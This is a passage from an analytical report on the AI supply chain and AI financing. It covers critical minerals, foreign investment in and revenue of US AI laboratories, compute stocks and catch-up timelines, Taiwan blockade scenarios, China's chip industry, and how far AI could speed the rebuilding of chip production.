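A renewed ban would affect some parts of the AI industry much more than others. The processor dies in an accelerator are made of silicon, but many of the lasers that send data between servers use gallium compounds, as do some newer power converters. Rare earth magnets position wafers inside lithography machines and drive motors in robots and vehicles. Rhodium believes that China could block American deployment of robots and self-driving vehicles through its hold on minerals, magnets and batteries. That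 would matter a great deal to a country trying to spread AI through its economy, but a company training a model with chips it already owns might not notice the effects of a ban for months.

### Ore is common, refineries are not

Akimitsu compares where minerals lie in the ground with where companies process them. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite. It has 52% of rare earth reserves and processes 90% of the supply. It has only 1.3% of cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's supply. For every mineral with data on both, refining is more concentrated than reserves. Akimitsu concludes that governments and companies created most of the concentration, and that industrial policy can reduce it.

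Gallium shows how this happened. Producers extract it from ore they are already processing into aluminium, not from dedicated mines. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Western plants still refine about a third of the world's alumina, which smelters turn into aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment without opening a mine. Since 2023, companies have announced such projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

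Other minerals take longer, because a new mine typically needs a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four to five years of construction. Akimitsu expects the refinery for its ore to take even longer. Investors also fear that Chinese companies will cut prices until a new competitor fails, so he recommends that governments guarantee purchases or set a minimum price. Substitutes offer little help with rare earths, because magnets made without them are about a tenth as strong. Switching to synthetic graphite would slightly increase dependence on China, which makes 91% to 94% of the battery-grade kind.

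Most new mines and refineries would open too late for a government that expects transformative AI before 2029, but stockpiles could help sooner. The world produces about 909 tonnes of gallium a year. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's output would cost about $0.9 billion, which is roughly the cost of 24 MW of capacity at Stargate UAE by Epoch AI's estimate. American buyers can stockpile gallium while China's export ban is suspended, though China's ban on exports to military users still complicates purchases for a national reserve. In the longer run, the gallium projects in Australia, Canada and South Korea would shift US dependence from China to allies.

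## Foreign investors and foreign customers

Money is easier to replace than chips or lithography machines, and American companies pay for most of the country's AI build-out themselves. Foreigners also buy shares in American AI companies, lend to them and pay for their services. A leader that gave up all this foreign money could probably still afford its next model, but would find later ones harder to pay for.

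### Foreign stakes in American laboratories

The largest foreign investor is SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. By the end of 2025 it had paid about $34.6 billion for shares in OpenAI. In February 2026 it promised another $30 billion in three equal payments, the last due in October. This second investment is about a quarter of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AnIntent's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO at a $965 Billion Valuation*. Two American companies, Amazon and Nvidia, promised $80 billion of the rest.

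Some of SoftBank's money also comes from American assets and lenders. The group sold its entire $5.8 billion stake in Nvidia in October 2025, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI, and it has borrowed from American banks as well as Japanese ones.

Fortune (2026) lists state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, Singapore's GIC helped lead the company's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and other foreign funds joined that round or the $13 billion one before it. Most of the amounts that individual funds invested are not public.

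| Investor | Investment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | $34.6 billion | Paid by end of 2025 |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | $30 billion | Due in instalments by October 2026 |
| GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi), Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Part of two rounds worth $43 billion | Rounds closed in 2025 and 2026 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $3 billion | Announced as completed in February 2026 |
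| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic shares | $0.5 billion | Paid in 2024 |
| MGX | Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture | $7 billion | Reported promise from 2025 |

Mubadala's purchase gave Anthropic no new money. The seller was FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, and the proceeds went to its creditors.

Even on generous assumptions, foreign investment in American AI laboratories is small compared with the capital spending of four large American technology companies. If SoftBank made every payment on time and foreign funds supplied half of Anthropic's two rounds, foreigners would have put about $89 billion into the laboratories since late 2024, including Humain's stake. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $740 billion for 2026, according to company plans that Fortune listed in October. The foreign investment equals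 about 8% of that $1.15 trillion, although some of the companies' spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI.

Much of the American investment in the laboratories comes from their own suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, which by October had agreed to buy at least $269 billion of compute from the three, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

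American stock markets can also supply very large sums at once. Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, and further sales brought its total to $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Some of this money may have come from abroad, since foreigners can also buy shares on Nasdaq. Some of Anthropic's proceeds may have gone to earlier investors, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed them to sell shares in the same offering. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the company was considering a listing in 2027.

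Foreign savings also reach the industry indirectly. The United States imports more than it exports, and it covers the difference by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets. Its current account deficit, which measures this gap, was about $1.1 trillion in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that AI adds to the deficit because a large share of the spending on hardware goes on imports. If foreigners stopped buying American assets, interest rates would rise for everyone. AI companies could probably outbid homebuilders and small businesses for the remaining savings, so the rest of the economy might suffer more than the AI industry.

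### Pledges and loans

Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in its 2025 trade deal with the United States, mostly through loans and guarantees from state-backed lenders. Japan releases the money project by project. The first three projects, announced in February 2026, came to $36 billion, including $33 billion for a gas power plant in Ohio meant to supply AI data centres.

South Korea set aside $150 billion of its $350 billion pledge for shipbuilding and agreed to pay the other $200 billion in cash, at no more than $20 billion a year. Even if a full year's $20 billion went to AI, it would add less than 3% to what the four big American companies planned to spend in 2026. Both governments made their pledges to get lower tariffs, so the totals reflect American bargaining power more than an American shortage of capital.

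Foreign lenders may matter more than either pledge, because companies are borrowing a growing share of what they spend on data centres. In February 2026, Alphabet sold bonds in sterling and Swiss francs, including a 100-year bond. The Japanese bank MUFG and America's JPMorgan led a $38 billion loan for data centres that Oracle will use in Texas and Wisconsin.

It is hard to tell how much AI debt foreigners hold. For example, the investment firm PIMCO bought most of the $27 billion of bonds that paid for Meta's data centre in Louisiana. PIMCO is based in California, but it belongs to the German insurer Allianz and invests for clients around the world. Foreigners own roughly a quarter of all American corporate bonds, which is a reasonable first guess for their share of AI debt.

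Losing these lenders would make borrowing more expensive but wouldn't end it. One extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year. Investors also have less power than suppliers once their money is invested. A machine gradually fails if ASML stops servicing it, but a foreign fund that falls out with Washington can only sell its shares to someone else.

### Who pays from abroad?

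About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's listing documents. The larger technology companies earn about half of their revenue abroad:

| Company | Revenue from outside the US | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 33% | 2025 |
| Microsoft | 49% | Year to June 2025 |
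| Alphabet (Google) | 51% | 2024 |
| Nvidia | 53%, by billing address | Year to January 2025 |

OpenAI is still a private company and has not published a comparable figure.

Anthropic's users are much more international than its revenue. The company said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, and that people in South Korea, Australia and Singapore used them more per head than Americans (Malay Mail, 2025). In its Economic Index that month, Anthropic put the American share of use at 21.6% and India's, the second largest, at 7.2%. But subscriptions provided less than 20% of its 2025 revenue. Most of the rest came from businesses that pay for each use, and a larger share of those businesses are American.

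OpenAI's users are also spread widely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. Many of them pay nothing. Sacra estimates that the worldwide total had passed a billion by August.

Revenue by country is a rough guide to where demand comes from. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an American software company uses Claude in a product it sells to programmers in Germany, Anthropic's accounts could count the German demand as American. Anthropic's dependence on foreign demand is therefore probably higher than a third.

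Nvidia's figure, by contrast, overstates the foreign share of its sales, because some of the chips it bills to foreign addresses end up in American data centres. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore provided 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but products shipped there provided less than 2%.

Microsoft earned about $137 billion abroad in the year shown, and Alphabet about $179 billion. Very little of that came from selling AI models. The foreign customers who contribute most to the American build-out may be the ones who buy advertisements on Google or pay for Microsoft Office. A ban on selling frontier models abroad would not affect most of this income, but if Europe shut out American cloud and advertising companies, they would have less income to pay for American data centres.

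### What OpenAI would lose

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $20.9 billion, and investors covered more than half of that.

An estimate of what it would lose without foreign customers needs three assumptions:

- A third of its revenue comes from abroad, as Anthropic's did in 2025.
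- Serving customers costs 40 cents for each dollar of revenue.
- Foreign users account for a third of that cost as well.

Anthropic spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra. That includes spending on things other than serving customers, so 40 cents is a plausible guess for OpenAI.

On these assumptions, OpenAI would lose $3.3 billion of revenue a quarter. The effect on its loss depends on what it did with the computing power that had served those customers:

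| Use of the freed compute | Saved or earned back | New quarterly loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops paying for it | $1.3 billion | $12.9 billion |
| OpenAI sells it to American customers at 30% less | $2.3 billion | $11.9 billion |
| OpenAI uses it for research | Nothing | $14.2 billion |

In the first case, the loss grows by $2 billion a quarter, or $8 billion a year, which is about 7% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026. If half of its revenue came from abroad, the quarterly loss would rise to $13.9 billion instead.

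The foreign share of serving costs could matter just as much, and it could be high because ChatGPT has many free users in poorer countries. If foreigners accounted for 60% of the cost of serving all users, dropping them would save $2.4 billion and the loss would rise only to $11.8 billion. At 83%, the savings would equal the lost revenue.

But OpenAI might not be able to stop paying for the compute right away. Fried reports that Anthropic's contracts run for years and require minimum payments no matter how much capacity it uses. If OpenAI's contracts are similar, its loss would be close to $14.2 billion until it found another use for the machines.

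Investors would also reconsider what the company was worth. In March, OpenAI sold about 14% of itself for $122 billion. If losing foreign markets cut its value by a third, it would have to sell about 21% to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but OpenAI could still raise the money as long as investors believed in its American business.

The best real test so far was a brief one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*), but warned investors that similar orders could last longer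 or cover more models.

Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, to $17 billion. Growth had been 144% the quarter before, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) doesn't establish how much of the slowdown came from the June order. The episode shows that a company can survive a short interruption, and that an order aimed at foreigners can make a laboratory lose American customers too. The calculation for OpenAI leaves out that loss of American customers.

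### Foreign users and scarce chips

Supporters of a frontier-first strategy can respond to the argument about revenue that, while chips are scarce, every accelerator used to answer questions from Brazil is unavailable for research. On this view, foreign users slow the leader down, and losing them would help.

Moving compute from foreign customers to research could speed up American laboratories considerably. Suppose they use half of their compute for research and half to serve customers, and a third of the customers' half serves foreigners. Moving the foreigners' share to research would raise research compute by a third, from 50% of the total to about 67%. If research compute normally doubles each year, the laboratories would reach that level about five months sooner than they otherwise would. That gain is significant because Rhodium Group estimates that the American lead has at times been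 as short as three months.

But foreign customers also bring in money that can buy more compute. In the OpenAI example, serving them costs $1.33 billion and brings in $3.33 billion, or $2.50 for each dollar spent. A laboratory that wants more compute for research is better off keeping those customers and spending the revenue on extra capacity, unless that capacity costs more than 2.5 times what it pays now. If serving costs are 58 cents per dollar of revenue, the threshold falls to about 1.7 times.

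Anthropic's accounts suggest that extra compute was scarce but still available to a company with enough money. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This was one of the main reasons an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic kept serving foreign customers while paying these higher prices for compute, which suggests that it thought their business was worth the chips.

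The American government might reach a different answer. If OpenAI outbids Anthropic for scarce chips, the United States has no more compute than before. The American total rises only if the chips would otherwise have gone abroad, or if higher prices lead to new factories. Most of those factories would open too late for a government that expects transformative AI before 2029. Such a government therefore has more reason than any single company to worry about the compute that foreign users take up.

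It would still have to make sure that the freed chips went to research, because companies might prefer to sell the capacity to Americans. Domestic demand looks strong enough to absorb much of it, since Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But competition is already pushing prices down. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Asian customers are also busiest while most Americans are asleep, so part of the capacity they use would be hard to sell at home.

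Some paying users may directly harm the leader. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Cutting off those customers would free chips and make copying harder, and Anthropic could do it without giving up law-abiding users in Japan or Germany.

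### Could the government pay instead?

The US government could afford to replace the foreign money. Foreign stakes of $89 billion over about two years come to roughly $45 billion a year, or 0.14% of the roughly $32 trillion US economy. The foreign revenue OpenAI loses in the example is smaller, at $13 billion a year.

Replacing all private investment would be much harder. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American output in their most expensive year. The same share today would be about $128 billion, enough for one funding round a year the size of OpenAI's in March. The four big technology companies planned to spend nearly six times that $128 billion in 2026. That is about three quarters of the American defence budget, and Congress would be very unlikely to approve that much outside a war or something close to one.

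The government could use cheaper tools, such as ordering AI services years in advance, guaranteeing loans, or buying shares as it did with Intel. A guarantee costs little at first, but taxpayers bear the loss if the borrower fails. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested federal support for the company's borrowing but soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Fear of losing to China could change that position quickly, but the government might still be slow to spend the money. TSMC's CHIPS Act award for Arizona became final only in November 2024, more than two years after Congress passed the law in August 2022.

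### The next model and the ones after it

Anthropic could almost certainly pay for its next model without foreign customers. At the end of September 2026, before its share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its compute contracts required it to pay $69.8 billion over the following 12 months. OpenAI is in a weaker position because investors fund more than half of its spending, but most of the investors it would have to persuade are American.

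Later bills are much larger. Anthropic's contracts commit it to about $447.5 billion before 2031, or $105 billion a year on average. A full year at its third-quarter pace would bring in $68 billion, with about $45 billion of that from American customers if the 2025 shares still held. Total revenue would have to rise by 55% to match the average annual bill, and American revenue would have to rise by about 130% to match it alone. These figures leave out salaries and other costs. Both increases look possible for a company whose quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but relying on American customers alone would leave less room for a slump or a strong new competitor.

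Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. No company's revenue can grow that fast for long, even with foreign customers. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, the laboratories may get there on money they have already raised, in which case foreign adoption will have been useful but not necessary. If it takes until the mid-2030s, foreign revenue is a hedge in case American investors become unwilling to keep funding them.

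## Whether a leader cut off from its suppliers could keep its lead or rebuild the chain

If the United States lost its foreign suppliers tomorrow, the accelerators already in its data centres would keep working. The case for doing without foreign suppliers depends on those accelerators being enough either to reach transformative AI before a rival catches up or to help rebuild the missing parts of the supply chain.

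### The stock and the flow

The stock is all the accelerators in working order at a given moment, and the flow is the number that factories add each year. A leader that loses its suppliers keeps its stock but gets no new accelerators.

Stanford HAI (2026) put the world's stock of AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, 60% of it is always less than a year old. A leader that had 100 units of compute when it lost its suppliers would then still have 100 a year later, instead of the 250 it expected.

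At that rate the world will have about 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 (17.1 × 2.5). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That gives the United States about 31 million and China about 4.3 million, a ratio of 7.2 to one. The five-to-one ratio from 2025 came from a count of known computing clusters, while the newer estimate uses customs records and Chinese production, so the higher ratio doesn't show that the American lead has grown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11%, measured by electricity use, and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031.

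Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How long until a rival catches up?

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, and its stock stops growing. The rival's stock grows by a factor g each year. After t years the rival has closed the gap if g^t = R, so

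t = ln R / ln g

The table gives the result for several growth rates, with a version in which 9% of the leader's chips fail each year.

| Rival's yearly growth factor | Leader 5 times ahead | Leader 7.2 times ahead | 7.2 times ahead, losing 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.0 years | 4.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.5 | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |

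If a fraction f of the leader's chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the formula becomes

t = ln R / (ln g − ln(1 − f))

The 9% comes from Tom's Hardware, which extrapolated from a 54-day training run at Meta in which faulty processors or memory caused 220 interruptions across 16,384 H100s. The rate is lower in newer data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) covers a job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, just under a third of them caused by processor and memory faults. With eight chips to a server, that is about 3% of chips a year, and some of those chips will have worked again after a restart. The software engineer Sean Goedecke cites an academic cluster that reportedly lost fewer than 20% of its chips in six years, or at most just over 3% a year.

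The rest of the equipment may be a bigger problem. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. Without repairs, 22% to 46% of the equipment would be out of service after a year. At the higher rate, the 2.8 years in the table would shrink to 1.5. But many of these failures involve parts that are cheap compared with an accelerator, so a government that feared a cut-off could stockpile spares.

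Old chips also stop being commercially worthwhile to run once newer ones do several times as much work for the same electricity, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). A leader without suppliers would have no newer chips to install, so it would keep the old ones running. CNAS reports that Meta is already extending the life of some older data centres because it can't get new servers fast enough.

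### Better software

Better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips do more. If both countries' algorithms improve at the same rate, the date of parity doesn't change. If the rival copies the leader's improvements six months late, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year (Aschenbrenner's estimate), the leader always gets 1.7 times (3^0.5) as much out of the same chips as the rival does. Against a rival that doubles its compute each year, this delays parity by about nine and a half months.

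The leader gains much more time if its algorithms keep improving faster than its rival's. If its software advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, a leader 7.2 times ahead has almost seven years before the rival catches up, instead of 2.8. If the factor is 2, the rival never catches up. People who expect a software-only intelligence explosion are counting on this result.

Evidence from recent models suggests that a leader cut off from new chips could lose its lead in models well before its rival had as many chips. With compute growing 2.5 times a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute is about two years behind in hardware. Yet Graylin put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, and in August 2026 Rhodium Group expected China to match Anthropic's Mythos within months. Chinese developers publish and borrow ideas, train on the answers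 of American models, and rent chips abroad.

The leader would also miss the improvements in memory and in the connections between chips that come with each new generation of hardware. A count of raw computing power leaves these out. Epoch AI, which took them into account, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

### Who else loses the supply

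The formula leaves out why the leader lost its suppliers, which affects the answer more than any factor it includes. A war over Taiwan would also stop most deliveries to China. China would then have to rely on its own factories, and its stock would not keep doubling.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it might make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Assuming steady growth in the years between and a starting total of 4.3 million at the end of 2026, China would reach the frozen American total of 31 million some time in 2031. Other Chinese chip designers could bring that date forward, but losing access to foreign machines and spare parts, which Epoch AI's scenario doesn't include, would delay it.

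A leader could keep its lead for perhaps four years after a disaster that hit everyone, but it would have far less time if it drove its partners to stop selling to it and sell to China instead. If Chinese buyers got half as much compute each year as Nvidia is producing in 2026, they would catch up in about 2.3 years. If they got as much as Nvidia's full output, they would catch up in 14 months.

### Blockade and war in Taiwan

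Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and a Chinese air and sea blockade of the island. It estimated the effects of a full year of each to make the results comparable, although it thinks a war might last a few months and expects a blockade to end much sooner. It considers both unlikely for now.

In the model, losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's most advanced processor chips and 31% of less advanced ones. Output in industries that use chips falls by the same percentage as their chip supply. A blockade cuts production of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60%, and of cars and household electronics by 30%. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and the losses outside China rise to 75% and 65% respectively. The model then adds lost trade and a fall in share prices.

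Other studies of a blockade reach quite different totals:

| Study | Event | US output | Chinese output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | – | −7% | −2.8% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association report (2022) | Blockade | −11% | −16% | – |

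The third row comes from Vision of Humanity, the institute's website, and the last from Finviz, a financial site that cites the New York Times. The industry's report puts the American loss in a blockade at more than three times Bloomberg's figure. These estimates depend heavily on how easily factories can do without a missing chip. Bloomberg says the world's loss in a war would exceed 15% if all production that needs chips stopped. Its American figures may also be too low, because they leave out Chinese bans on mineral exports and may understate a crash in AI shares.

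In every study that gives figures for both countries, China's economy loses more than America's. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. This gives Beijing a reason to avoid a blockade, though governments have started wars that cost them more.

None of these totals counts AI separately. The damage there would be much greater than 62%, because TSMC makes and packages almost all accelerators. At the growth rate above, factories would add about 64 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If a blockade began on 1 January and lasted all year, accelerators already packaged would keep reaching customers for about eight weeks, adding roughly 6.5 million H100-equivalents. The world would end the year with about 50 million instead of 107 million. Bloomberg adds that restarting exports could take months if the factories had stood idle.

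Higher prices would matter little by comparison. ITIF (2025) cites a US International Trade Commission working paper, which found that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. For a B200, that would add about $530 to the cost of the dies, less than 2% of the selling price. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* finds that there are "generally no good options" after a severe loss of supply without earlier investment in factories elsewhere.

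### Would a rival wait?

The calculations so far assume that the rival responds only by buying or building chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the rival would also interfere with the leader's project. A superintelligence would endanger other states if the leader could use it to dominate them or lost control of it. They would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

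Sabotage would do more lasting damage to a leader without suppliers, because the leader couldn't replace what it lost. If attacks destroyed 30% of the leader's chips, a rival that doubled its own stock every year would catch up six months sooner. Rebuilding a supply chain also takes years and requires large factories that satellites can see, so rivals would have plenty of warning.

A threat of sabotage may still fail to deter the leader. The rival has to know how far the project has come, and its own data centres are open to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Besides deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make its own advanced chips so that a crisis over Taiwan can't cut off its supply.

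### What China has managed without partners

China's chip industry is the best evidence of how hard rebuilding would be. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to building most of the AI supply chain on its own. Beijing set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, and the United States stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020. So China has had at least six years of strong pressure, along with a great deal of money and a huge electronics industry.

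SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its best chips without EUV, on a process it calls N+3. Epoch AI puts this process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

Yields are harder to establish because SMIC doesn't publish them. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. If that figure applies to a single die of 665 square millimetres, the yield formula gives about 0.14 faults per square centimetre, twice the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate for TSMC. Huawei has since moved to dies of about 400 square millimetres for its Ascend 950. At the same fault rate, 58% of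 those would work, but each has less room for circuits.

Memory limits Huawei even more. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei has filled the gap with whatever memory it could find, as Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows:

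| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old stocks from Samsung, and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of Huawei's chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Many of the processor dies in Huawei's 910C reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. The chips with Chinese HBM have the computing power of only about 120,000 H100s, a seventh of Huawei's total for the year.

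That total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia makes. Huawei's newest chip delivers about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The think tank CFR calculates that 3 million imported H200s would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

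China's lithography programme has gone further than many people expected. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with parts salvaged from older ASML machines. It filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI thinks usable machines will probably come after 2030. To meet even the 2030 date, China would have to go from a prototype to volume production in about five years, a step that took ASML 13 years.

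Software is also an obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

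China has built a working chip industry, but its chips are about four years behind in performance and its production volume is much further behind. It did this while still buying foreign machines, spare parts and materials, so a country that lost all of those at once would have a harder time.

The United States would start from a better position than China. It has Intel and a large chip equipment industry, and it would begin with 31 million H100-equivalents, compared with China's 4 million. Even the 6,250 wafers a month that American packaging lines might handle in 2028 would yield about 1.4 million B200s a year, equal to roughly 3 million H100s and three times what Huawei could make that year with Chinese memory. But the American accelerators would need HBM, and Micron will have little or no American-made HBM by then. Without Korean memory, American designers might have to accept slower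 memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR.

### An industrial explosion

People who think AI would solve this problem often have in mind what Forethought calls an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories and robots, which build still more. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases. Forethought's earlier work on the subject estimated how fast each might go:

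| Phase | What happens | Possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI plans the work and tells people what to do | Ten times the output within a few years |
| Autonomous replicators | Robot factories build more robot factories | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Tiny machines assemble products atom by atom | Doubling in days or weeks |

Davidson and MacAskill find the case for self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that a factory able to build a copy of itself doesn't need a new idea each time, whereas research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. They also note that limited natural resources would eventually slow the growth.

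The middle phase looks fast enough to help a leader without suppliers. If domestic factories met a tenth of its demand for chips and doubled their output every year, they would meet all of it after 3.3 years (log₂ 10) if demand stayed constant. The leader could expect to stay ahead for about that long.

However, doubling works only for things the country already makes. The United States has no factory that produces complete EUV machines or the mirrors inside them. For those products, the important number is the time needed to make the first good one. The leader could run its existing EUV machines harder in the meantime, but a new chip factory would have to wait for new machines.

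### What AI can speed up

Rebuilding combines work that AI can do in a data centre with work that takes place in the physical world. If the thinking takes T₁ years and the physical work T₂, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the total is

T = T₁/s + T₂

Suppose rebuilding the chain would take eight years, half of it spent on thinking and half on physical work. AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the total to just over four years, and AI that thinks a million times as fast would save only another two weeks. To get down to about two years, the leader would also have to do the physical work in half the time. Real projects do both kinds of work at once, which shortens the total, but they can't finish sooner than their longest sequence of physical steps allows.

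A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and much of that time is spent on clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Robots working around the clock might build faster, and a government could waive permits in an emergency. But the factory would still need hundreds of specialised machines, many of them from the foreign companies that had stopped selling.

Testing may be harder to shorten. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so engineers who change an early step wait about that long to see its effect on a finished chip. They can therefore complete only about four successive rounds of trial and error a year. AI could simulate more of the process, choose better experiments and run hundreds of them in parallel. If it cut the number of rounds from eight to three, bringing a new process up to good yields would take nine months instead of two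 years. A gain of that size is plausible, but cutting testing to a few weeks seems much less so.

Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experienced workers have and rarely write down. AI-directed labour could help, because a camera and a headset might let a novice follow instructions from an AI that knew the job. But the AI would first have to learn the job, and the best records of how to run a 2 nm line or polish an EUV mirror belong to TSMC and Zeiss. Some of this knowledge is already in the United States, at Intel and in TSMC's Arizona plant. An AI could work out the rest by experiment, but that would again require slow rounds of testing.

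### Evidence so far

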